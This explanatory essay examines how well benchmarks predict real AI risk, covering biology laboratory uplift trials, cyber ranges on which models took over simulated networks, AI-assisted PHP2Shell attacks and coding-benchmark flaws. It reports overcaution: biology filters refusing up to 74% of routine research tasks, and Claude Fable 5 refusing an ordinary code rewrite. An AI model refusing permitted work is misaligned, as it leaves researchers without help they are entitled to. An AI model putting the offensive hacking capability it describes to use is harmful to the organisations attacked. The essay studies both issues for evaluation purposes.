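Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes with practice, keeps novices from doing dangerous biology. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The disagreement matters because models are improving. Better models will remove the obstacle if novices fail because the advice is wrong, but they will help only a little if novices lack practical skill, and in that case benchmarks will continue to overstate the danger.

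*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done laboratory work. The study is based on the view that people untrained in biology often lack practical skill more than knowledge. But the pilot had no more than ten participants, too few to measure how much AI helps.

The Active Site trial is better evidence. Its participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and half had the best AI models then on sale, but about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may convey a technique better than reading about it. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users lost some confidence that the models were helping,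 while people without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to recognise common failures and years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Their case depends heavily on this premise, which outsiders cannot easily check because a detailed defence would be dangerous to publish.

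Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems. A great many people can therefore learn laboratory work, but nearly all of these students presumably had teachers and a laboratory with experienced people, which a lone novice would not have.

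The trial is a fairer test of their estimates, because nobody taught its participants. Half of the people without AI met a demanding accuracy standard for handling liquids within about three days, and more than half had learned to grow cells by the end. On these results, the estimates look about right, or even cautious. But about one person in five never met the standard for liquids, and most people failed at each of the other three tasks.

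*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also asked three AI models from 2024 how to recover a live virus, and report that the models gave accurate guidance. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills, but it is a single case from chemistry, and because it was chosen for its success, it cannot show how many others failed. The conversations show that a model can give good guidance to people who know what to ask, but in the Active Site trial, novices with newer models often got bad guidance.

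The trial's results do not fit a simple version of either view. AI helped most with growing cells, which people usually learn by working beside someone experienced, and least with choosing the DNA. If practical skill were the main obstacle and AI could help only with knowledge, the reverse should have happened. Bad decisions stopped more people than poor technique did in this task, but both were serious obstacles. Wrong choices stopped 31 people, and 17 of the 29 who made both choices correctly still failed to produce the right DNA.

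On balance, the reanalysis weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard. It covers only one task in one trial, and it comes from an organisation that had already argued publicly against the idea. But its main finding is a recount from notebooks, which other researchers with access to the records could check.

Repeating the trial with current models would be the most direct test of whether practical skill was the main obstacle. After seeing the 2025 results, but before the reanalysis, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that about 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If 25% completed the same tasks in a repeat with the same kind of people, while the group without AI stayed near 7%, practical skill could hardly have been the main obstacle. If only 7% of AI users completed them despite much better advice, that would be strong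 evidence that it was.

Practical skill may also matter less if machines do more of the work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Requesting an experiment there takes much less skill than doing it by hand. But skilled people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the study does not show that novices could use such a system for dangerous work. A novice would still need access to such a laboratory, which its operators could refuse.

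### How a trial can understate the danger

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, wrote in a post for the research organisation METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI can do in the real world. The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide what they were doing, and the researchers had simplified some tasks and separated them. An attacker would also have to get past the filters that Active Site had removed. But other features could make AI look less dangerous than it is.

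**The participants were not skilled users of AI.** They had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, although a picture of a failed experiment can give more information than a novice's description. Some people hardly used the models at all. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often did better alone also suggests that novices leave much of a model's ability unused. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model better. After a model's release, other people may also build tools that make it easier to use.

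More use might not have helped. Among AI users, neither the amount of use nor the number of uploaded images predicted success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test. But the estimate for the amount of use was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit, and the amount of use does not measure how well people used the model.

**The trial lasted only eight weeks, while an attacker could keep trying for a year.** The 39 sessions came to 156 hours, and the rules did not allow participants to study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. AI users were further along at most of the intermediate steps when the trial ended, so some of them might have finished with more time. But more time would also have helped the other group catch up. Half of the AI group had succeeded at growing cells after about 31 days, and half of the other group after about 45 days. If the trial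 had stopped after five weeks, AI would have looked more useful on this task than it did after eight. A longer trial would probably raise the success rate in both groups, but it might widen or narrow the gap between them.

**The models are out of date.** METR reports that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial's results appeared about six months after the last session, and developers have since released several further generations. The reanalysis identified particular mistakes that stopped people in 2025 and that newer models no longer make. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

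**An average can hide a few people whom AI helps enormously.** Even if most novices failed with AI, the danger could be serious if the model made a few of them capable of causing great harm. If one person in a hundred would benefit enormously from AI, the chance that a group of 77 included no such person would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. Even if the group did include one, that person's success would not be enough to distinguish AI's effect from luck. Hong and colleagues looked for kinds of people whom AI helped more than others and found none, but they could test this only for growing cells and with small groups.

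**Novices may be the wrong people to study.** The trial tested whether AI could enable a beginner to do basic laboratory work, not whether it could help a trained biologist do something harder, such as designing a new threat. Trained biologists can describe a problem properly and recognise a bad answer, and the novices seem to have struggled because they could do neither. Trained biologists also succeed more often without AI, so a smaller relative gain could still add more successes per attempt. But there are far fewer specialists than novices, and probably few people in either group want to cause an epidemic, so it is unclear which group is more dangerous.

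Trials with experts would be much harder to run. Righetti points out that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the task is to discover something new rather than follow an established procedure. Such research would also need closer oversight, because a successful team might have created something dangerous.

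## Hacking tests compared with attacks and repairs in the world

Evaluators have hardly any real biological attacks to compare with biology scores, but they can partly check hacking scores against records of real attacks and repairs. Software companies publish the flaws they repair, security firms count attempts to exploit them, and some victims report break-ins. These records are incomplete and seldom show which AI model, if any, an attacker used.

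### What the tests score

A hacker needs two skills. *Vulnerability discovery* is finding a flaw in software, and *exploit development* is working out how to use a flaw to make the software do something it should not. Most hacking tests measure exploit development.

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Other benchmarks use known flaws in real software. The model usually gets a description of the flaw and has to crash the program or take control of it. The most realistic tests are *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack.

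Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects about fifteen such tests and shows how much a score depends on the marking. CyberGym asks models to crash programs using 1,507 known flaws. Frontier models can cause a crash more than 95% of the time, but a crash is supposed to count only if it comes from the flaw described. The instructions do not make this clear, so a model may lose marks for misunderstanding the task. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow an attacker to take control. A model that succeeds 300 times has exploited 33% of all the flaws, but about 51% of the exploitable ones, using the midpoint of that estimate.

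Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Several benchmarks report the success rate for a single attempt, while OpenAI counts one of its own simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would score 10% by the first method and about 81% by the second, if its attempts are independent. The 81% is more relevant when an attacker can retry unnoticed, while the 10% is closer to the attacker's real chance of success when the first failure sets off an alarm.

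Few hacking tests include an alarm or anyone to respond to it, which makes attacks look easier than they are. But the same tests can understate what a criminal could do with a mediocre model, because the evaluator chooses the target, while a criminal can search thousands of organisations for one that has neglected its repairs. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's collection focuses on defence.

### A network with no planted flaw

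Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has had to keep building harder simulated networks for its hacking tests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's new model had improved further on puzzles and significantly on multi-step attacks. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

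In that range, as in a puzzle, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find, but a real network may have no such route. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in every run they completed, both OpenAI models took over the part of the network they had been told to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

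GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²), so the true rate is probably higher than that. But all twelve runs were on one network. Runs against twelve different companies would have been much better evidence about companies in general.

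Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours. She also lists AISI's many caveats, including that the network had automatic protection but no security staff. AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software had no updates from September onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

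Other differences from a real company may have made the task harder. Zero Energy had no employees to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a large organisation. The models also worked without human help. AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

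The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on defending their computers, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies reports that the agency warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet the agency's basic standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but that helps only if someone is monitoring the network. This seems a fair reading of a test on one network that had good security but no staff to respond to an attack.

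### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it considered the model's hacking skills dangerous. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's review, published in June, addressed the dispute by combining the fifteen or so benchmarks into one index. It then fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025 and measured how far each new model lay above the line:

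months ahead of trend = (model's index − index expected on that date) ÷ normal rise per month

If the index normally rose by two points a month, for example, a model 14 points above the line would be seven months ahead. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The sceptics had understandably overlooked this jump. Some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, not the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, so they could hardly show an improvement. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

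The evidence for a jump in exploit development is therefore good. But the seven months measure progress on tests, and nobody has shown how many more attacks a month of that progress produces.

Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for vulnerability discovery, so it used public records of repairs. It counted the serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations among those that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. At first sight, this is the kind of outcome data that biology evaluators lack.

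The trouble is that Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were suddenly searching much harder. Roughly,

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

The May figure means the organisations reported 3.6 times as many serious flaws as usual. If they searched three times as much, the number per search rose by only a fifth. If they searched no more than before, it rose 3.6-fold. To tell which explanation is right, somebody would have to give an older model the same budget and the same code.

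Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding flaws. A startup called AISLE says that even small, freely available models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence if those models saw only the relevant piece of code, since recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for one.

The software library curl is a harder case because programmers had already examined it heavily, reportedly with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, a positive predictive value of 20%. As with tracing apps, however, this value depends on the base rate. In code with almost no flaws left, even an excellent searcher will be wrong about much of what it reports. Still, curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview found problems at a more advanced level than earlier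 tools had.

On other software, the model's main advantage may have been fewer false alarms. Suppose an expert takes one hour to check a report. If 20% of reports are correct, the expert spends five hours for each real flaw, but if 80% are correct, only an hour and a quarter. Epoch AI thinks that this time saving, together with better judgement of which flaws are serious, could matter in practice even if Mythos Preview found few flaws that older models would have missed. Partners also praised the model, though they had received free use of it.

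### The attacks of autumn 2026

If better models cause more attacks, the number of observed attacks should rise, but for several months it did not. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing repairs at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The situation was much the same on 3 November. By then, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month.

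Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The reports conflict less than they seem to, because victims may take weeks to discover and report a break-in, and AI-assisted attacks can become more common without a matching rise in attacks overall. The announcement, as described in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), gave no count, so outsiders cannot tell how large the rise was.

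According to the NCSC, the attackers used automated tools built for organisations to test their own defences, along with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency saw. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Hacking benchmarks mostly miss the harm AI can do by increasing the number of attacks. Suppose human attackers try 1,000 organisations and break into 2% of them, for 20 victims. If AI lets them try 10,000 but halves the success rate to 1%, there are 100 victims. A test of skill would rank the AI below the humans, even though its use led to five times as many victims. A model's price and ease of use may be better indicators of this danger than its ability to exploit a difficult flaw.

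The figures for AI-assisted attacks also depend on which ones defenders notice. The NCSC says the current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect. With quieter tools, the recorded number of attacks could fall while the true number rose.

### Two flaws in PHP

In October 2026 many security experts expected a disaster from two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites. PHP's maintainers released repairs on 21 October, and the flaws soon became known as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) groups them with other "AI-discovered flaws". However, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found the bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody repaired them. In 2026 a different team, with help from AI, turned them into working attacks and warned PHP's maintainers. By this account, AI contributed mainly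 to exploit development, the skill in which Epoch AI found the clearest improvement. This does not show that Mythos Preview was involved.

Attempts to exploit the flaws soon surged. According to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), dozens of experts said by 23 October that none had succeeded. By 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, and another researcher had recorded 35 successes against deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation had been reported. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* quotes a security executive, Denis Calderone, who distinguished between a large number of attempts, an attack that works on one particular server, and an attack that works on many kinds of server. The number of attempts is a poor proxy for break-ins, much as a high benchmark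 score is for end-to-end success.

*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported a few confirmed successful attacks on 29 October, along with an alleged break-in at servers affiliated with the US government. The security company Dream attributed the break-in to a suspected Chinese group, which had taken control of 25 servers on 25 October. There were therefore already victims on the 26th, when there were no reports of any.

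Attacks using this pair of flaws succeeded at very different rates. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts against its monitoring servers by 28 October and only two successes, or about one in 100,000. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the group Dream described had narrowed about 19,000 possible targets to 240. If all 25 compromised servers were among those 240, the group compromised about one target in ten. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because one counts attempts and the other counts targets, and the group had tailored its attack to one make of equipment. But they suggest that success depends heavily on preparation and the choice of target, which test designers usually settle in advance.

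Irei asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims is not enough to tell. Whittaker points out that the largest web hosts received the repairs before the public announcement, which probably protected a great many servers. The flaws were also difficult to exploit. One security firm reportedly had an attack that worked on ordinary servers but did not release it, so mass exploitation may have been closer than one would guess from the number of victims.

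### Which model was responsible?

Attack reports are even weaker evidence about a particular model. Dream found Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, installed on the attackers' equipment, along with a hacking program set up to use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Many of the attackers' scripts also looked partly AI-written. These traces suggest that the attackers used AI, but they don't show how much each model contributed or whether the group would have succeeded without any of them.

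Measuring uplift requires knowing how similar attackers fared without the model, which the biology trials tried to measure with novices. Developers can examine how customers use the models on their own servers, but nobody can monitor an open model running on a criminal's computer. Restrictions on access further complicate the comparison, because a very capable model that few people can use may contribute to fewer attacks than a weaker one that costs almost nothing.

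The model is occasionally known. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords or keys. These incidents show that the models could get into some real systems, but they do not provide a success rate because nobody chose the systems as a sample.

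Public records can therefore support a general claim about AI, such as that it has made familiar attacks cheaper. They can also confirm a danger that a test had only suggested. They cannot yet show that a model scoring ten points higher causes more harm. Researchers could measure that kind of relationship between the NHS app's risk score and infections.

### From passing tests to acceptable code

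Software engineers have gone further in replacing a poor proxy, because they can ask the person who would have to maintain the code. For years the standard measure of AI coding was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then changes the code to fix it. The change counts as correct if it passes tests that the model has not seen.

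OpenAI said in February 2026 that the SWE-bench Verified benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Suppose a model can solve 60 out of 100 problems. If the tests reject ten of its correct solutions, and it has memorized the answers to ten problems it could not otherwise solve, it will still score 60, but only because the two errors cancel out. An equally good model that had not seen the answers would score 50.

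A code change can pass even perfect tests and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or solve the problem in a way that causes trouble later. A project's *maintainer*, who decides which changes to accept, might reject it for any of these reasons.

In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them (add them to the project). In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, so even the best model tested fell short of that standard about half the time. Comparing this score with an old SWE-bench Verified score would not show how much that benchmark exaggerated models' abilities, because the problems differ as well as the grading.

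Asking whether a maintainer would accept a change comes closer to measuring useful work, but maintainers disagree with one another and can miss faults. The PHP bugs, for example, had been in the language for more than a decade. A grade given soon after a change is written also cannot show whether the change will fail a year later, or how much time a programmer would spend correcting the half that fell short. To learn that, researchers would have to follow AI-written changes after projects accept them and count the repairs.

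## Acting on a proxy known to be imperfect

A health official or an AI developer often has to decide before anyone can improve the measurement. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let p be the probability of the target event given what the proxy shows, C the cost of a needless precaution, and L the cost of missing a real event. Someone who acts wastes C with probability 1 − p, and someone who does nothing loses L with probability p. Acting is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

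p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a missed event is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the probability of the event is above 5%. A warning that is wrong nine times in ten is therefore still worth acting on, because it implies a 10% probability.

L is the harm that the precaution would have prevented, minus C, because the precaution costs C even when the danger is real. C + L is therefore the total harm prevented, and a precaution that costs more than this is never worth taking. If a filter would stop half of all attacks, only half of the damage counts toward C + L.

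### Quarantine, or only a test

Suppose that a needless quarantine takes away 10 days of ordinary life, and that quarantining an infected person who would otherwise get no warning prevents 250 days of illness and isolation among other people. L is then 250 − 10, or 240 days, and officials should order quarantine when p is above 10 ÷ 250, or 4%.

The share of flagged people who later tested positive gives a rough estimate of p. That share was 24% for contacts found through Israeli interviews, far above the 4% line, and 6.0% for people alerted by the NHS app in late 2020, a little above it. For people flagged by the Shin Bet, it was 3.5%, just below the line. But if only half of the infected people in that group took a test, the true figure was 7%, and quarantine was justified. When p is close to the line, the right decision can depend on how many infections went unrecorded.

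A less burdensome precaution can be justified by weaker evidence. Suppose officials instead ask people to take a test, which takes a tenth of a day and prevents 125 days of harm, half as much as quarantine. The threshold for acting then falls to 0.1 ÷ 125, or less than one in 1,000. The Shin Bet's 3.5% would be too low to justify quarantine but about 40 times the threshold for a test.

### The alerts of July 2021

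England lifted most of its remaining Covid restrictions on 19 July 2021, while infections were high. In the week to 21 July, the NHS contact-tracing app sent a record 689,313 alerts in England and Wales, advising people to stay at home for up to ten days. Newspapers called the surge in alerts the "pingdemic". As many as 900 workers at Nissan's Sunderland car plant were reportedly isolating, though some may have been alerted by a human tracer rather than the app. Supermarkets and meat processors also ran short of staff.

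Over the longer period Ferretti and colleagues studied, about 3.4% of alerted users reported a positive test. At that rate, roughly 23,000 of the people alerted in the peak week would have reported one, and about 666,000 would not. The government estimated that the app was preventing up to 2,000 cases a day in early July, which works out at about 50 alerts for each case prevented at the peak.

The case for quarantine could have weakened even if the alerts were as accurate as before. A factory can cover for one absent worker, but it may have to stop a production line when fifty are at home, so C rises with the number of alerts. By then, most British adults had also received two vaccine doses, which made a missed infection less serious and lowered L. Both changes raise the probability needed to justify quarantine. False alerts can also reduce the app's sensitivity later, because annoyed users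 delete it.

The government first let up to 10,000 workers at important food sites take daily tests instead of isolating. From 2 August, when a user without symptoms tested positive, the app alerted contacts from the previous two days instead of the previous five. This change left the Bluetooth measurement as it was but dropped earlier contacts, who had less of their quarantine left to serve. From 16 August, fully vaccinated contacts in England no longer had to isolate, and officials advised them to take a test.

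Weekly alerts had already fallen to about 396,000 by 28 July as reported infections dropped, so the change to the app does not explain that fall.

### Filters, or no release

Suppose that unnecessary biology filters would cost a developer and its users $50 million. Suppose also that a dangerous model without filters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage and that filters would have prevented. Filters on a dangerous model would then prevent $1 billion of damage on average, so the developer should switch them on if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5% ($50 million ÷ $1 billion).

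The earlier example of a saturated benchmark began with a 10% probability of danger. A high score raised it to 15%, and a low score cut it to 1.4%, or to only about 8% if the testers might have missed the model's best performance. If filters are warranted above 5%, the developer should use them even before seeing a score. A high score would not change that decision, and only a low score from a thorough test would justify leaving the filters off. So a benchmark that is useless for proving danger can still be worth running.

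Withholding the model costs more than adding filters. If it would cost $500 million and prevent the same $1 billion of damage, the developer would need a probability above 50% to justify it. A probability of 15%, which is enough to justify filters, would be too low.

The weakness of this calculation is the one chance in 1,000, which nobody can measure. If the chance were one in ten, filters would be justified whenever the probability of danger exceeded 0.05%, and it would exceed that even after the best low score. If it were one in 100,000, filters would prevent only $10 million of damage on average, less than they cost, so no benchmark result could justify them. People who disagree about safeguards may agree about every test score and differ only in their guess about this chance. The quarantine example also used an invented L, but epidemiologists can at least estimate how many people an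 infected person infects.

### Biologists who cannot get an answer

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much filters hinder legitimate researchers. It tested 16 configurations, each a model combined with software for running it as an agent, on two sets of biology tasks. The 61 routine tasks came from published research. One asked for small proteins that would bind to a toxin in cobra venom, as in work on antivenoms. The other 46 were fictional requests with a concealed hazard, such as one for help producing an unnamed protein that could be identified as a toxin from the attached file.

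The 16 configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, so the configurations that caught more hazards were mostly those that also refused more routine tasks.

Most refusals came from companies' filters, which stopped requests before the model worked on them. With GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. The filters seem to have reacted to words such as "pathogen". When the researchers asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. This gain is small and was measured on few requests, because the filters blocked so many.

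The benchmark is harder on filters than ordinary use would be, because its writers filled the routine tasks with alarming words and kept such words out of the dangerous ones. A careless attacker who names a pathogen would be easier to stop. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a developer may have reason to refuse some of them. Still, a 74% refusal rate seems too high for analyses that scientific journals had been willing to publish.

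Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes a refusal with even less to do with weapons. Patro maintains a widely used program for measuring gene activity and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. Claude Fable 5 immediately refused on safety grounds and offered to pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Patro had already rewritten several similar programs with the older models. The false alarm wasted some time and lost some goodwill, but the new version was eventually finished.

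Anthropic had expected such complaints. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many the filter misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

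Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, and Anthropic admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Such research is hard to separate from the blocked topics. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Sending a blocked question to a weaker model lowers C, because the user still gets some answer. Checking who the user is lowers p, because a request about a virus is less likely to be malicious when it comes from a known vaccine laboratory. Anthropic lets biomedical organisations apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. Treating p as zero for these organisations would be a mistake, since a few attackers might work in them.

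### Where Anthropic drew the line

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stronger protections. The company's policy required them if a model reached the threshold for helping people with basic training, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not show it for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company prepared the measures before it had a model that might need them.

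Anthropic also limited the consequences of being wrong. The new filters targeted long chains of instructions for making a weapon rather than single facts such as the formula of a nerve agent, and the company said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Epoch AI found no strong evidence that models of the time could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. Those judgements are consistent if missing a real danger would be much worse than blocking some questions.

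A model crosses the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons. Anthropic has tolerated more doubt about this threshold. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 was below it but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it either.

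The November decision rested partly on an exercise in which people worked with the model for up to 16 hours. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" and often overestimated how new an idea was. If a shortage of expert judgement is what limits the development of new weapons, a model with these failures does not replace an expert.

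Other results from the same exercise were less reassuring. The graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in the allotted time without the model. These are opinions, and participants may misjudge what they could have done alone. But a developer that cared most about speed would have seen its measure nearly double, even though the feasibility results gave little cause for alarm.

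Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have put it above. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold since the previous report, which makes judgements from before and after the update harder to compare.

Mowshowitz's more serious criticism is that each new model does a little better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement is too small to cause concern. A model may one day overcome the remaining weaknesses all at once, and Mowshowitz doubts that these tests would give warning.

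The earlier example of a project with ten independent steps shows how this could happen. If a model's users succeed at each step 50% of the time, they complete about one project in 1,000. At 70% per step they complete 2.8% of projects, and at 90% they complete 35%. The first 20-point rise in step scores adds fewer than three percentage points to the completion rate, while the second adds about 32. Real steps are not independent, so the jump may be smaller. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives an example from programming, where the use of AI agents grew rapidly once they were good enough for many real tasks. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can predict where such a point lies in biology.

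One defence is to set the threshold for acting below the dangerous level by at least as much as one new model might gain over the previous one. This would cause more false alarms, and developers would need to know roughly how big a gain to expect.

### Trials twice a year

In the post for METR, Righetti proposes that researchers run laboratory trials about twice a year to learn how far to trust the benchmarks, which developers would continue to run on every new model. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work.

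The cost comparison somewhat understates how expensive trials are relative to benchmarks. Testing another model on an existing benchmark is fairly cheap, while a new trial needs new participants and weeks in a laboratory. Righetti answers that models overtake human experts on most benchmarks within months, after which the benchmarks lose much of their value. But if developers use trials to check benchmarks, they will have to pay for both.

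A useful trial would probably also have to be bigger. In the first trial, about 6.6% of people without AI completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. Righetti says that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. That is true if everyone may use all the models, but measuring each model's effect separately would require a group for each.

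Trials are also slow, which matters more when they find that a model is safe, because that finding can't be relied on after the next big improvement. A finding of danger remains useful for later models too. As a reader commented under SecureBio's post, if one model clearly helps novices, its more capable successors presumably will too.

Righetti's plan works only if a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, the company can tighten its filters after a few months of higher risk. Once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy and run it without filters. L then includes all later misuse, so the company needs the evidence before the release. In its post, METR also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because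 early use helps engineers reduce false alarms.

### Ranking the evidence

SecureBio ranks the evidence about biological risk from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models on a computer, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. It argues that computer tests, which include its own VCT, give the best evidence for the money. SecureBio says that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a good trial costs millions. Righetti's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench suggests that the gap is sometimes smaller or absent.

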